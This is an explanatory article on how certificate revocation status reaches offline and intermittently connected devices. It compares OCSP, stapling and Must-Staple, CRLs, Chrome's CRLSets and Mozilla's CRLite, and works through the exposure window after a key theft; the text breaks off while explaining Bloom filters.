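# Distributing revocation status to offline and intermittently connected devices

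## Why a revoked key can still be accepted

Certificate revocation is the withdrawal of a digital certificate before its expiry date, usually because someone has stolen its secret key or the holder no longer has the right to use it. Websites, phones, industrial controllers and AI accelerators all use certificates to prove who or what they are, and an issuer may have to revoke any of these certificates. The issuer can declare a certificate revoked quickly, but it is hard to inform everyone who might encounter it, and hardest when devices have a poor connection or none.

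### Keys, certificates and dates

A device that has to prove its identity holds a key pair. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce digital signatures. Anyone may have the public key, which is used to check those signatures. A valid signature shows that the signer holds the private key, but not who the signer is. To link the key to an identity, an issuer signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a named site or device. On the web, the issuer is a certificate authority (CA); for many devices, it is the company that made the chip. The site or device that shows its certificate is the presenter, and whoever checks it, such as a browser, server or attestation service, is the verifier. A relying party then acts on the verifier's result, for instance by releasing a decryption key. The verifier and the relying party are often the same machine.

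No verifier can store the public key of every issuer. *RFC 5280* (Cooper, 2008), the certificate standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes the usual solution. The verifier starts with a small number of trusted public keys, called roots, and follows a chain of signatures. A root key has signed the certificate of an intermediate issuer, which has signed the device's certificate. The verifier can check each signature offline. Because tampering would invalidate a signature, certificates can be sent over untrusted networks and stored without protection. But copying a private key does not change the certificate, so the signature checks still pass after a theft and do not reveal it.

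Each certificate carries a start date and an expiry date. Cooper defines the time between them as the period for which the issuer promises to maintain information about the certificate's status, a narrower promise than most people would guess. The expiry date may be meaningless for devices, because when a certificate should last as long as the hardware and no sensible date exists, the standard tells the issuer to enter the last second of the year 9999.

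An issuer revokes a certificate to declare that nobody should trust it any longer, even though it has not expired. *PKI Scalability Issues*, Slagell and Bonilla's survey of public key infrastructures (the systems of issuers, certificates and directories), cites an estimate by the US standards institute NIST that an issuer should expect to revoke about 5 percent of its certificates each year because keys are lost or compromised, and another 5 percent because people leave.

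The issuer announces revocations through status statements, which are signed, dated messages about which certificates are good or revoked. One form is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list of the serial numbers that an issuer has revoked. The other is a reply under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the verifier asks about one certificate and is told that it is good, revoked or unknown. The two forms differ partly because they date from different periods. *Certificate Revocation Paradigms* observes that offline use mattered when the certificate format was created, and that OCSP suits an online world.

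A status statement carries two important dates, thisUpdate and nextUpdate. On a CRL, thisUpdate is the date of issue; on an OCSP response, it is the time at which the issuer knew the status to be correct. nextUpdate is the time by which the issuer will have something newer. *RFC 9919*, a profile of OCSP for very large systems by Ito, Wilson and colleagues, requires the verifier to reject a response once nextUpdate has passed. Cooper is less strict about CRLs, saying that the verifier should use a "suitably recent" list, as defined by local policy.

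Status statements carry dates because a verifier often gets them from a source it has no reason to trust, such as a mirror site or the presenter itself. Slagell and Bonilla point out that a dishonest directory cannot remove a serial number from a signed list without invalidating the signature. It can only withhold the list or supply an old one. The old list was accurate when the issuer signed it, so the verifier can tell that it is out of date only by checking its dates.

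### One stolen key

In this example, the presenter is a gateway, a small computer that sends readings from a remote pumping station, and the verifier is the control server that receives them. On day 0, a contractor copies the private key from the gateway. The certificate is public, so from then on the contractor can use a laptop to impersonate the gateway.

Nobody notices until day 3, when an engineer sees the same gateway connecting from two places and reports it. The issuer investigates and revokes the certificate on day 4, then publishes a new list that includes the certificate's serial number on day 5. Until day 4, no protocol could have warned the control server, because there was no revocation to report.

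Even after the issuer publishes the new list, a control server that holds the previous one goes on accepting the laptop until that list expires. The previous list lacks the gateway's serial number, but its signature is still valid and its nextUpdate date may be some days ahead. According to Cooper, a revocation does not reliably reach verifiers until every list in circulation is due for replacement, which may take an hour, a day or a week depending on how often the issuer publishes.

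A control server can still accept a revoked key if it has downloaded the new certificate revocation list (CRL) but not started using it. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which describes a design for automatically shutting misbehaving devices out of a network, reports this problem with FreeRADIUS, a widely used login server. FreeRADIUS reads the CRL into memory only when it starts. In lab tests, reloading its configuration did not refresh that copy, so the server would still accept a revoked certificate until someone restarted it.

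### Which messages can still arrive

How long the old list can do harm depends on which parties can reach the issuer or an up-to-date copy of its statements. Here, a party is "online" if it can reach either of these and "offline" otherwise. The gateway and the control server can always reach each other, since otherwise there would be no decision to make about accepting a key.

In the first case, the verifier is offline and the presenter is online, as when a control server sits on an isolated plant network but the gateway has a mobile connection. The verifier can't fetch anything, but the presenter can fetch a statement about its own certificate and send it with the certificate. A whole CRL can run to megabytes, so a shorter proof helps. Slagell and Bonilla describe one from the cryptographer Silvio Micali. For each certificate, the issuer picks a secret 100-bit number Y₀ and applies a one-way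 function F, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, 365 times. It puts the result, Y, in the certificate. On day i of the certificate's year, if the certificate is still good, the issuer releases the result of applying F to Y₀ 365 − i times. The verifier applies F another i times and checks that the result matches Y. Nobody can work out tomorrow's value from today's, because that would require reversing F. The presenter carries only 100 bits of proof, and the verifier needs only the certificate and the date to check it. However, the issuer must guard a secret for every certificate.

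In this arrangement, whoever presents the key also supplies the statement of its revocation status. A thief will therefore withhold any statement that the key has been revoked and keep presenting the last one that showed it as valid until that statement expires.

Revocation is easier to check when the presenter is offline but the verifier is online. The control server can query the issuer or download the latest list even if the gateway has no connection. Methods that require the presenter to fetch something fail, because an offline gateway cannot collect a statement about its own status or renew a certificate that is about to expire. A verifier that relies on the presenter for proof will reject an honest gateway whose status it could have looked up itself.

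When both are offline, no new revocation information arrives over a network. A verifier can still consult a CRL it stored beforehand, as D'Onghia, Berbecaru and Lioy (2026) note in *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future*, though the contents may be days old. *How to design a Public Key Infrastructure* (2024), which deals with central bank digital currencies, is therefore a little too strong about CRLs when it concludes that neither they nor OCSP apply to offline payments. People can also deliver revocation lists by hand. *Towards security recommendations for public-key infrastructures for production environments* (2021) suggests delivering them to offline devices along with firmware updates, and stresses limits on certificate lifetime for devices cut off from the public network.

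Many devices connect only now and then. Each contact can bring a complete list or a new proof, so the longest gap between contacts must be compared with how long a list or proof stays acceptable. Slagell and Bonilla remark that a proof valid for only an hour would be quite secure but would force its holder to go online every hour. A worse problem is that a verifier that fails to reach the issuer cannot tell an ordinary outage from a thief blocking its traffic.

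### How long the exposure can last

So a good deal turns on what the verifier does when no current statement arrives. Under hard-fail it refuses the certificate. Under soft-fail it accepts. Hard-fail puts a ceiling on the exposure window, the time from a key's compromise until verifiers stop accepting it:

*exposure window ≤ discovery time + publication delay + min(validity of the status statement, maximum age the verifier accepts) + clock error*

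The first statement that contains the revocation appears after the discovery time and the publication delay have passed, so the last statement without it can be dated no later than that. The verifier will accept this outdated statement until its nextUpdate date or until it is older than the verifier's own limit, whichever comes first. If the verifier's clock runs slow, acceptance lasts longer by the amount of the error. This upper limit on acceptance time holds regardless of connectivity, even if a thief blocks every message from the issuer, provided that the verifier tests the dates at each decision and on the copy it is actually using. The FreeRADIUS case shows that it is worth checking whether the verifier does this.

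The maximum age is the only term that the verifier sets itself. *RITM* (2016) ties this limit to the delivery interval, Δ. A box on the network path adds a new status statement to passing traffic every Δ, and the client rejects any statement older than 2Δ. The limit can also vary with risk. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes ChainIT's payment protocol, in which a transaction's risk determines whether a stored status is enough or the system must make a live query.

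Clock error may matter for a device with no network. Ito and colleagues let verifiers accept a response slightly past its nextUpdate date to allow for imperfect clocks, and mention a tolerance of one day where time synchronisation is poor. That tolerance is also part of the last term. Anyone who can set the verifier's clock back can make that term as large as they like.

The gateway's issuer follows the deadlines set by the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules for the web. The Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* give a CA 24 hours to revoke a certificate after it obtains evidence of a key compromise, and another 24 hours to publish a new CRL after it records the revocation. These two periods make up the two days between day 3 and day 5. The same rules allow an OCSP response to be valid for between eight hours and ten days. This example assumes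 that the issuer's CRLs are also valid for ten days, and that a wrong clock can add one more day.

| Days | Verifier with no age limit of its own | Verifier with a two-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery time | 3 | 3 |
| Publication delay | 2 | 2 |
| Smaller of statement validity (10) and maximum age | 10 | 2 |
| Clock error | 1 | 1 |
| Longest exposure | 16 | 8 |

Without an age limit, the contractor's laptop may get in until day 16, eleven days after the issuer published the revocation. The two-day limit halves the total time, but a shorter limit would help little more. Even if the verifier required a statement signed that second, six days would remain, three of which passed before anyone knew of the theft. No protocol limits how long a theft takes to discover, and with a careful thief that could easily be the longest part of the delay.

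The two-day limit also makes a control server refuse every gateway, including honest ones, once it has gone more than two days without contact. The limit that restrains the thief therefore also determines how long an honest verifier can keep working while disconnected, and much of the disagreement over revocation is about how long that limit should be.

Soft-fail removes that constraint, but also the protection. If the verifier accepts a certificate whenever it cannot get a current statement, a thief who can block statements can use the key until the certificate expires. *Revocation doesn't work* (ImperialViolet, 2011) describes an experiment that made status checks fail and found that the browsers of the day still let the user through. On the web, the CA/Browser Forum limits the damage by allowing certificates issued since March 2026 a life of at most 200 days, and the maximum falls to 100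 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. If the gateway's certificate had 180 days left when the contractor copied the key, soft-fail would raise the ceiling from 16 days to 180. If it was a device certificate that expires in the year 9999, there would be no practical ceiling.

### A new report from an old thief

Certificates also underpin attestation, in which a device signs a report about its identity, firmware and configuration so that a distant party can decide whether to trust it, as NVIDIA's AI accelerators do. In the architecture of the IETF's *RFC 9334*, the signed report is the evidence, and the manufacturer's certificate ties the signing key to real hardware. The device's state may change right after it signs, so the verifier needs some indication that the report is recent. This can be a timestamp, or an identifier that a central service sends out periodically, but Tschofenig,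 Brockhaus and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols*, observe that current technology commonly uses a nonce, a random number that the verifier sends and the device returns inside the signed report. All of these methods establish evidence freshness, meaning how recently the device signed its report. They do not establish status freshness, which is how recently the issuer vouched for the device's certificate. A thief who holds the device's key can sign a new nonce as promptly as the device could. The resulting report is seconds old, correctly signed and false, and a verifier whose last status update from the issuer is ten days old will accept it. The IETF warns that attackers with a compromised key can forge evidence, and it lists the revocation check separately, as part of validating the certificate chain.

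### Three views of how status should travel

Engineers favor three broad approaches to keeping revocation status fresh enough. The first is to ask the issuer about each certificate when it is used, and either the verifier or the presenter can make the request. The second is to give every verifier the full list of revocations in advance, so that it can check any certificate locally. The third is to issue certificates that expire within days, so that an issuer who wants to revoke one can decline to renew it.

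## Asking the issuer about each certificate: OCSP, nonces and stapling

An issuer knows about a revocation before anyone else, so asking it is the most direct way to learn a certificate's status. Under OCSP, a verifier names one certificate, and a server called a responder, which the issuer runs or authorizes, returns a signed answer. The IETF's standard for the protocol, *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013), mentions large stock trades and high-value transfers of funds as decisions that may need fresher information than a periodic list can supply.

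A control server can check one gateway's certificate with a small OCSP response, whereas with a CRL it has to download the issuer's whole list of revocations. Chung, Lok and colleagues, in *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (2018), cite earlier measurements of CRLs as large as 76 megabytes. In a sample exchange that Ito and colleagues publish with their OCSP profile, the request is 99 bytes and the response is 931. A verifier with little memory or a slow radio link can handle messages of that size, and it doesn't have to store a list between checks.

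The answers can also be very recent. If the gateway's issuer answered every question from its live records, the contractor's laptop would lose access on day 4, when the issuer revoked the certificate. With the ten-day list, the laptop might have kept its access until day 16.

### One request and one response

The request identifies a certificate by its serial number and by separate hashes (short fingerprints computed from the data) of the issuer's name and public key. Serial numbers are unique only within one issuer, and two issuers might choose the same name, so Santesson and colleagues include the key as well. The request is usually unsigned, so anyone may ask about any certificate.

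The response has more parts. These are the main ones, with the values from the sample by Ito and colleagues:

| Field | Meaning | Value in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate identifier | The certificate that the answer is about | Serial number 27979789 |
| Status | Good, revoked or unknown | Good |
| thisUpdate | Latest time at which the responder knew the status to be correct | 3 April 2024, 12:37:47 |
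| nextUpdate | Time by which newer information will be available | 10 April 2024, 12:37:47 |
| producedAt | Time at which the responder signed | 2 April 2024, 12:37:47 |
| Responder identifier | The name of the signer, or a hash of its key | Hash of the responder's key |
| Signature | Covers all the fields above | ECDSA signature, with the responder's certificate attached |

A "good" response means, at a minimum, that the issuer has not revoked any current certificate with that serial number. Santesson and colleagues warn that the issuer may never have issued such a certificate. A responder may instead answer "revoked" for a serial number that the issuer never used, with a revocation date of 1 January 1970. "Unknown" means that the responder has no information, usually because it does not serve that issuer, and the verifier may then try another source.

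The dates in the sample are also inconsistent. The responder signed on 2 April but gave 3 April as thisUpdate, which the standard defines as a time when the responder knew the status to be correct. A verifier that received this response on the day of signing should consider it unreliable, because thisUpdate was still in the future. Chung and colleagues found 15 real responders, 3 percent of those they measured, that also returned future dates. Another 85 set thisUpdate to the moment of the request, so a device whose clock runs a few seconds slow would reject their answers as not yet valid.

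An issuer can delegate the signing of responses by giving the responder a certificate marked for OCSP signing, which accounts for 591 of the sample's 931 bytes. A verifier can't rely on the responder to report that its own key has been stolen. Issuers can tell verifiers not to check whether the responder's certificate has been revoked. Ito and colleagues recommend doing this and giving the certificate a short life, so that verifiers stop accepting a stolen key once the certificate expires.

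Responders do not sign error messages, so anyone who can alter the verifier's traffic can forge one, including the "tryLater" that a responder returns when it is temporarily unable to answer. The verifier therefore learns no more from an error than from getting no response.

### What a nonce adds

Anyone can replay a signed response until its nextUpdate date, unless the verifier puts a nonce in its request. As in attestation, a signed response that contains the nonce must have been created after the request. Sharma's *Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Nonce Extension*, which sets out the current rules, requires any nonce a verifier sends to be at least 32 random bytes.

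In the formula for the exposure window, a nonce reduces the age of the status statement to almost zero. It also removes the clock error, since the verifier can tell that the reply is new without checking a date. That could help a device with a poor clock, as long as it has a connection.

To include a verifier's nonce, the responder must sign a new response for every request. Large CAs prefer to sign one response per certificate in advance and give copies to everyone who asks, often through another company's caching servers. These responses cannot contain the verifier's nonce, because the verifier has not yet chosen it when the response is signed, and adding it later would invalidate the signature.

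It is hard for a large CA to sign a new response to every OCSP request. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, reports that Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA, received about 340 billion OCSP requests a month at its peak in 2025. Caching servers handled more than 140,000 requests a second, and Let's Encrypt's own servers handled 15,000. If every request had carried a nonce that the response had to include, caches could not have answered them, and Let's Encrypt would have had to sign well over 100,000 responses a second.

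The standards therefore let a responder leave the nonce out. Ito and colleagues tell verifiers to rely on the dates when the nonce is missing, rather than reject the response for that reason alone. This largely removes the nonce's protection against attack. As Sharma points out, an attacker on the network path can intercept the request and return an older, unexpired response without a nonce. A verifier that knows its responder always returns nonces must reject such a reply, but OCSP gives the responder no way to announce this. The verifier has to learn it another way, such as from a setting that the device maker supplies.

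A nonce also proves only that the signature is new. The responder may have consulted an old or faulty database before signing, and a nonce would not expose that error. To find disagreements between OCSP and CRLs, Chung and colleagues queried responders about 728,261 unexpired certificates that CRLs listed as revoked. Five responders returned "good" for a total of 11 of these certificates. Two of the CAs explained that they kept separate databases for the two services. Another responder dated its revocations between seven hours and nine days later than the matching CRL did.

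### Stapling, and a device that never contacts the issuer

Plain OCSP is useless to a verifier that cannot reach the responder. Stapling gives the job of fetching the response to the presenter, which sends it along with its certificate. AWS IoT Core, Amazon's cloud service for connecting devices, offers this for its server certificates. In this case the device is the verifier, and it needs to know whether it can trust the server to which it is about to send data. AWS's *Server certificate configuration for OCSP stapling* describes a process that comes down to five steps:

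1. Every hour, IoT Core asks the responder about its own server certificate and stores the answer.
2. A device opens a connection using TLS, the protocol that authenticates and encrypts most internet traffic.
3. IoT Core sends the device its certificate and the stored OCSP response.
4. The device checks the response's signature, status and dates, just as it would if it had fetched the response itself.
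5. The device and the server finish setting up the encrypted connection.

The device needs the issuer's public key, a reasonably accurate clock and the connection it was going to make anyway. It can work behind a firewall that allows traffic to only one address. Because the issuer signs the response, the device does not have to trust the server to report its own status honestly. Ito and colleagues recommend that both sides of a TLS connection support stapling, and say that other client-server protocols could use the same method.

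AWS calls this a real-time check, which overstates how current the response is. The hourly request keeps an honest server's staple up to date, but a thief with the server's key can still staple the last good response until it expires. The device cannot rule this out with a nonce, because even an honest server fetches its response before the device connects.

If an hourly request fails, IoT Core keeps using the most recent valid response. Once that response expires, IoT Core deletes it and sends the certificate without a staple until a request succeeds. The device must then either connect without the staple or refuse the connection.

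Stapling can also work from client to server. TLS 1.3 lets a server ask a client to send an OCSP response with its certificate, according to a rule quoted in source code comments on Searchfox. The control server on the isolated plant network could therefore ask the gateway for a response, which the gateway could fetch over its mobile connection. Both need software that supports this. The original form of stapling covers only the presenter's own certificate, so they also need a way to handle the intermediate issuers' certificates. Chung and colleagues note that an extension to cover the rest of the chain saw little use. TLS 1.3 attaches each response to a particular certificate in the chain, so responses for the intermediates can be included too.

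### Must-Staple

Ordinary stapling is optional, so a thief can leave the staple out. If the verifier accepts the certificate anyway, stapling speeds up checks for honest holders but doesn't stop the thief. In 2015 the IETF addressed this with an extension, usually called Must-Staple, that an issuer can add to a certificate. A verifier that supports the extension must refuse the certificate unless a valid OCSP response comes with it. The issuer's signature covers the extension, so a thief cannot remove it.

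Suppose the gateway's certificate had the Must-Staple extension and its issuer's responses were valid for seven days. The contractor could obtain a good response just before the issuer revoked the certificate on day 4 and use that response until day 11, or day 12 if the control server's clock was a day slow. Under soft-fail without Must-Staple, the contractor could have used the certificate for all of its remaining 180 days.

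Must-Staple applies hard-fail only to certificates whose owners request it. A browser that refused every certificate without a status would break sites whose owners had never heard of stapling. Owners who request Must-Staple accept a considerable risk, because every browser that follows the rule will refuse to connect if the site's server cannot get a response or fails to send the one it has. The site depends on its CA's responder, its own server software and its visitors' browsers all working properly.

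### How ready the web was in 2018

From 25 April to 4 September 2018, Chung and colleagues queried 536 responders about 14,634 certificates every hour from Oregon, Virginia, São Paulo, Paris, Sydney and Seoul. In every hour, at least one responder failed to answer. The paper reports an average failure rate of 1.7 percent, but its figures by location range from 2.2 percent in Virginia to 5.7 percent in São Paulo, so the true average was probably higher. Two responders never answered queries from any of the six places, and 29 others never answered queries from at least one of them.

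Temporary outages, typically of a few hours, affected 36.8 percent of the responders. Because a few large CAs serve most popular sites, one outage could affect many sites. When Comodo's responders failed for two hours on 25 April, clients in Oregon, Sydney and Seoul could not fetch the status of about 163,000 of the million most popular websites. Eight responders were reachable but always returned unusable replies, such as an empty reply, the character "0" or a page of JavaScript.

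These failures would have been much more serious for plain OCSP than for stapling. Half of the responders' answers were valid for a week or more, so a server that fetched its staple early could easily have survived an outage of a few hours. Chung and colleagues concluded that responder outages should not prevent wide use of Must-Staple. Logs from the caching company Akamai offer some support. Its servers contacted roughly 20 responders over about 60 hours without a failure, though that is too short a time to judge how often rare outages occur.

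The web servers were a bigger obstacle. Chung and colleagues tested the two leading programs, Apache and Nginx, against their own responder. Neither stapled by default. With stapling switched on, both waited for the first visitor before fetching a response. Apache made that visitor wait, while Nginx sent the certificate without a staple, so a browser that obeyed Must-Staple would have refused it. Apache also kept sending responses after they had expired. When it could not reach the responder, it discarded its stored response even if that response was still valid, and when the responder returned an error, it passed the error on to visitors. A responder outage could therefore take down a site running Apache within minutes, even if its stored response was valid for days. Nginx kept the old response until it expired.

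Chung and colleagues tested browsers with a Must-Staple certificate from Let's Encrypt on a server with stapling turned off. All 16 combinations of browser and operating system requested a staple, but only Firefox on Windows, macOS, Linux and Android rejected the certificate when the server didn't send one. The other 12 combinations accepted it without querying the responder directly.

Site owners had little reason to take the risk for the sake of one browser's users. Of nearly 113 million valid certificates that Chung and colleagues examined, only 29,709 had the Must-Staple extension, and Let's Encrypt had issued 97 percent of those. Google's browser developers considered the same weaknesses and decided to wait. In *Feature request*, a discussion about adding Must-Staple to Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, one reply attributes the decision to user metrics showing that the feature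 was "not quite ready for prime time". The servers' faults gave browser makers a reason not to enforce Must-Staple, and without enforcement the faults did too little damage to make anyone hurry to fix them.

### Privacy, load and outages

The main objection to OCSP in recent years has been privacy. When a browser asks a CA about a site's certificate, the CA learns which site someone is visiting and from what network address. Aas says Let's Encrypt chose not to keep this information, but might have kept it by accident or faced a legal order to collect it. Others may also see the request, since the sample request address given by Ito and colleagues uses unencrypted HTTP. In a network of devices, the same requests could show who was checking which device, and when.

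Stapling answers this objection well wherever presenters use it, because only the presenter contacts the issuer, and only about its own certificate. In 2018 only about 35 percent of popular sites with OCSP-enabled certificates stapled. For the rest, a browser that wanted OCSP status had to ask the CA, which revealed the visit. In browser tests by Chung and colleagues, every browser requested staples, but most did not require one. These results do not fit the account in heise online's *Schedule published*, which attributes the failure of stapling to browser makers.

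Stapling also reduces the number of requests. IoT Core makes 24 requests a day for a server certificate, however many devices connect. But the issuer still has to sign responses for all its certificates, including those that nobody uses. heise online counted over 387 million valid Let's Encrypt certificates when the withdrawal was announced. A CA of that size that renewed each response twice a week would sign about 1,280 responses a second, nearly all for certificates whose status had not changed. With a CRL, the issuer signs one list, and certificates that haven't been revoked require no extra work.

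Stapling reduces the effect of outages because the presenter needs the responder only once in each validity period, instead of at every connection. If a response is valid for a week, IoT Core's hourly schedule allows as many as 168 attempts to replace it. An issuer that shortens the validity period to limit what a thief can do also reduces this protection. Chung and colleagues found three responders in Taiwan whose responses were valid for two hours and were replaced every two hours, leaving no overlap. A short delay in signing could leave every presenter without a valid staple. Another 11 responders issued responses valid for more than a month, the longest for 1,251 days. Such responses would outlast almost any outage, but a thief could keep using the longest for more than three years.

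Slow checks used to be another complaint about OCSP, but caching removed most of the delay. Chung and colleagues cite studies that measured a median delay of 291 milliseconds for an OCSP check in 2012 and 20 milliseconds in 2016. Checks became faster because clients received copies of responses signed in advance, instead of the newly signed answers that had been OCSP's main attraction. Ito and colleagues even require verifiers to store and reuse valid responses. A verifier that reuses a seven-day response may have no newer information than one that holds a seven-day CRL.

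### Let's Encrypt turns off its responders

Let's Encrypt launched with only OCSP and added CRLs in 2022. In August 2023, the CA/Browser Forum voted to make OCSP optional for public CAs, and according to heise online the same change made CRLs mandatory. In July 2024, Let's Encrypt announced in *Intent to End OCSP Service* that it would stop supporting OCSP as soon as it could. By then, only Microsoft still required OCSP in its root program, the rules under which a browser or operating system maker trusts CAs. Let's Encrypt planned to set an end date once Microsoft dropped the requirement, and it published a timetable that December.

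Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* set out three steps. From 30 January 2025, Let's Encrypt refused requests for Must-Staple certificates, except from accounts that had obtained one before. On 7 May, it began refusing those accounts' requests too and stopped putting OCSP addresses in new certificates, which already included CRL addresses. *Removing OCSP URLs from Certificates* (lenaunderwood, 2025) confirmed the removal that day. On 6 August, 91 days later, Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP responders. Its certificates lasted 90 days, so every certificate with an OCSP address had expired by then.

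Privacy was the main reason, but Aas also cites the considerable resources that OCSP had taken up every year, and writes that CRLs had made it unnecessary. Let's Encrypt also said that few browsers supported Must-Staple and that popular web servers still stapled in ways that risked taking sites offline, which closely matches what Chung and colleagues had found six years before.

Let's Encrypt expected little disruption for websites, since most OCSP software accepts a certificate when it cannot get an answer. It was less sure about other software, and told people who used its certificates for other purposes, such as virtual private networks, to check that their programs would work without an OCSP address. Programs that required a status, as the standard intended, were the most likely to break.

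### Who still uses OCSP

By late 2026, OCSP has a much smaller role on the public web than it once had. The CA/Browser Forum lets each CA decide whether to offer it, and Let's Encrypt's decision to set a date for ending OCSP suggests that Microsoft no longer requires it either. Google's own CA, Google Trust Services, delayed removing OCSP support until 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time to change their systems (*October 2025*, 2025). Firefox now checks a compressed list of revocations that it stores locally.

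CAs may keep their OCSP responders, and engineers are still working on the protocol. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9919 on The Lightweight Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Profile* (2026) announced the profile by Ito and colleagues in July 2026, almost a year after Let's Encrypt shut down its responders. Two of the profile's four authors work for the CAs DigiCert and SECOM, and a third works for Apple. The IETF's *C509 Revocation* (2026), from the same month, proposes compact CRLs and OCSP messages for devices with little memory or bandwidth. It builds on a certificate format that typically cuts the size of such devices' certificates by more than half.

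Device makers and cloud providers have different needs from browser makers. AWS lets customers connect IoT Core to their own private responder if each response is at most 4 kibibytes, and NVIDIA runs an OCSP service for its AI accelerators. In a private network, one organization may control the certificates, the responder and the software on every device. It can require a nonce or a staple by changing its own settings, whereas Must-Staple on the web needed the cooperation of hundreds of responders, two server projects and every major browser. The devices' requests also go to the organization itself, so logging them is less of a privacy risk. The risk is greater for a company that asks an outside chip maker about its accelerators, because each request may reveal which chips the company is using and when it checks them.

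## Giving every verifier the full list: CRLs, CRLSets and CRLite

A company that downloads a chip maker's whole list of revoked accelerators reveals only that it wanted the list. It can then check any chip, as often as it likes, without contacting the chip maker again. A browser that holds a list of revoked web certificates gives its user the same privacy.

Local lists also work when the verifier cannot reach the issuer, and they are harder for a thief to defeat than OCSP under soft-fail. A thief can defeat soft-fail OCSP by blocking the verifier's query during the attack, but ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post by Google's Adam Langley, points out that defeating a list requires blocking every update from the moment of revocation onwards.

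In 2017, *CRLite*, by Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, gave the example of a laptop that downloads the day's revocations at home and then joins a hostile network in a coffee shop. Blocking the CA's servers there doesn't stop the laptop from checking for revocation, because it already has the data. The paper argued that such a verifier can therefore use hard-fail.

Every verifier downloads a great deal of data it will never use, and its copy starts to go out of date as soon as it arrives. For years, these drawbacks seemed to rule out complete lists for the web.

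### CRLs and delta CRLs

APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) reproduces a typical CRL, which Let's Encrypt signed on 22 April 2026. The list contains 1,562 serial numbers, each with a revocation date, and its nextUpdate date is nine days after it was issued. To use a CRL, a verifier finds the list's address in the certificate, downloads the list, checks its signature and dates, and searches it for the certificate's serial number.

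The signed part of the list also includes the list's address. A large CA may split its revocations among many lists and sign them all with the same key. Without the address, an attacker could give the verifier a valid, up-to-date list from the same CA that would never include the stolen certificate's number.

At about 37 bytes an entry, a list like this one is roughly 58 kB. A control server that deals with a single issuer could easily download that every day. A browser, however, may encounter a certificate from any public CA, and according to Mozilla's August 2025 announcement, *CRLite*, those CAs have about 3,000 active CRLs totalling 300 MB. The only way to keep a copy up to date is to download the lists again.

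A browser could instead fetch each CRL when it first needs it, but then it depends on the network at that moment and downloads a lot of data. In a simulation by Larisch and colleagues, browsers that used only CRLs had downloaded about 1 MB after visiting some 20 sites. Browsers that preferred OCSP took about 1,000 sites to download as much.

Delta CRLs reduce the repetition. The issuer publishes a full list occasionally and, in between, short lists of changes since the last full one. A control server that holds full list number 40 can apply a delta based on number 40 and be up to date, but a server that holds only number 39 has to fetch a newer full list first. The software vendor Evertrust notes that verifiers must keep track of these numbers and of which stored lists belong together, and that many programs don't support delta CRLs.

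### Chrome's selection

Before 2012, Chrome responded to a serious incident with a software update, which took effect only when the user restarted the browser. Google then began sending a separate list, called a CRLSet, that works without a restart. Google kept this list small by leaving out most revocations. ImperialViolet justified the omissions by arguing that the vast majority of revocations are purely administrative.

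According to Mozilla, recent CRLSets take up 600 kB and contain about 35,000 of the web's 4 million revocations, a little under 1 percent. Google does not publish how it selects them, as The Chromium Projects' *CRLSets* acknowledges. Schanck's *Clubcards for the WebPKI* compares the CRLSet of 16 October 2024 with a survey of all public CRLs on the same day. The CRLSet contained 28,669 certificates, and the survey found 28,575 that CAs had revoked with "key compromise" as the stated reason. Google had announced a few months earlier that it was adding such revocations. The CRLSet therefore probably consisted mostly of certificates whose keys were reported as compromised, a more systematic selection than Mozilla's term "hand-picked" suggests.

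Selecting revocations by reason works only if CAs state the reason. Mozilla found that about half of all revocations have no reason code, and suspects that some certificate owners prefer not to advertise a security problem. Even when there is a code, it often doesn't clearly indicate the level of risk. If the gateway's issuer had revoked its certificate without giving a reason, a list filtered by reason would probably have omitted it, and the contractor's laptop would have kept its access.

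In *Introducing CRLite* (2020), Mozilla also objects on principle to browser makers enforcing only some revocations, because this disregards the wishes of everyone who requested the others. It concedes that if browsers enforce every revocation, a CA could censor a website by revoking its certificate, but answers that the site could go to another CA. That remedy depends on there being enough independent CAs to choose from.

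Much of this dispute depends on the size of the list. If a complete list is no larger than a partial one, a browser maker has little reason to guess which revocations matter.

### Building a complete list

Larisch and colleagues proposed CRLite in 2017, and Mozilla later built it into Firefox. Its compressed list can give wrong answers about certificates that don't exist, but it must be right about all those that do. Whoever builds the list must therefore know of every certificate, revoked or not.

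That became possible with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs to which anyone can add certificates but from which nobody can remove them. Browser makers require CAs to log the certificates they issue. Mozilla's *Design of the CRLite Infrastructure* (2020) describes how Mozilla turns the logs into a list:

1. A program reads every new entry in every known log and stores the certificates that have not expired.
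2. Four times a day, another program downloads the CAs' CRLs and checks their signatures and dates.
3. The program compares the two collections. Any unexpired certificate that appears on its issuer's CRL goes into the revoked set, and the rest go into the good set.
4. It encodes the two sets as a compact filter, and separately encodes the revocations that are new since the previous run.
5. A further program tests the result, partly to make sure that it won't stop Firefox itself from working, and approves it for distribution.
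6. Each copy of Firefox downloads the data and checks certificates against it locally.

The second step used to be much harder. In January 2017, Larisch and colleagues had to send OCSP queries for some 12 million certificates that had no CRL, nearly all from Let's Encrypt. The queries took about 11 hours. Let's Encrypt now publishes CRLs, and Mozilla requires CAs to disclose where their CRLs are.

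A browser that uses CRLite has to trust Mozilla to copy the revocations correctly, because the CAs sign their own CRLs but not the compressed filter. Larisch and colleagues proposed publishing all the inputs so that anyone could rebuild the filter and compare. Their audit log came to 200 GB, too much for an ordinary user but manageable for a CA or a research group. Mozilla's original system also published its source data for audit.

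### A filter cascade by hand

The original CRLite used Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To store an item, a program computes one or more positions from it and sets the bits there to 1. To look up an item, the program computes the item's positions again and checks those bits. If any of them is 0, the item is not in the filter. If all of them are 1, either the item was stored or the bits were set when other items were stored.

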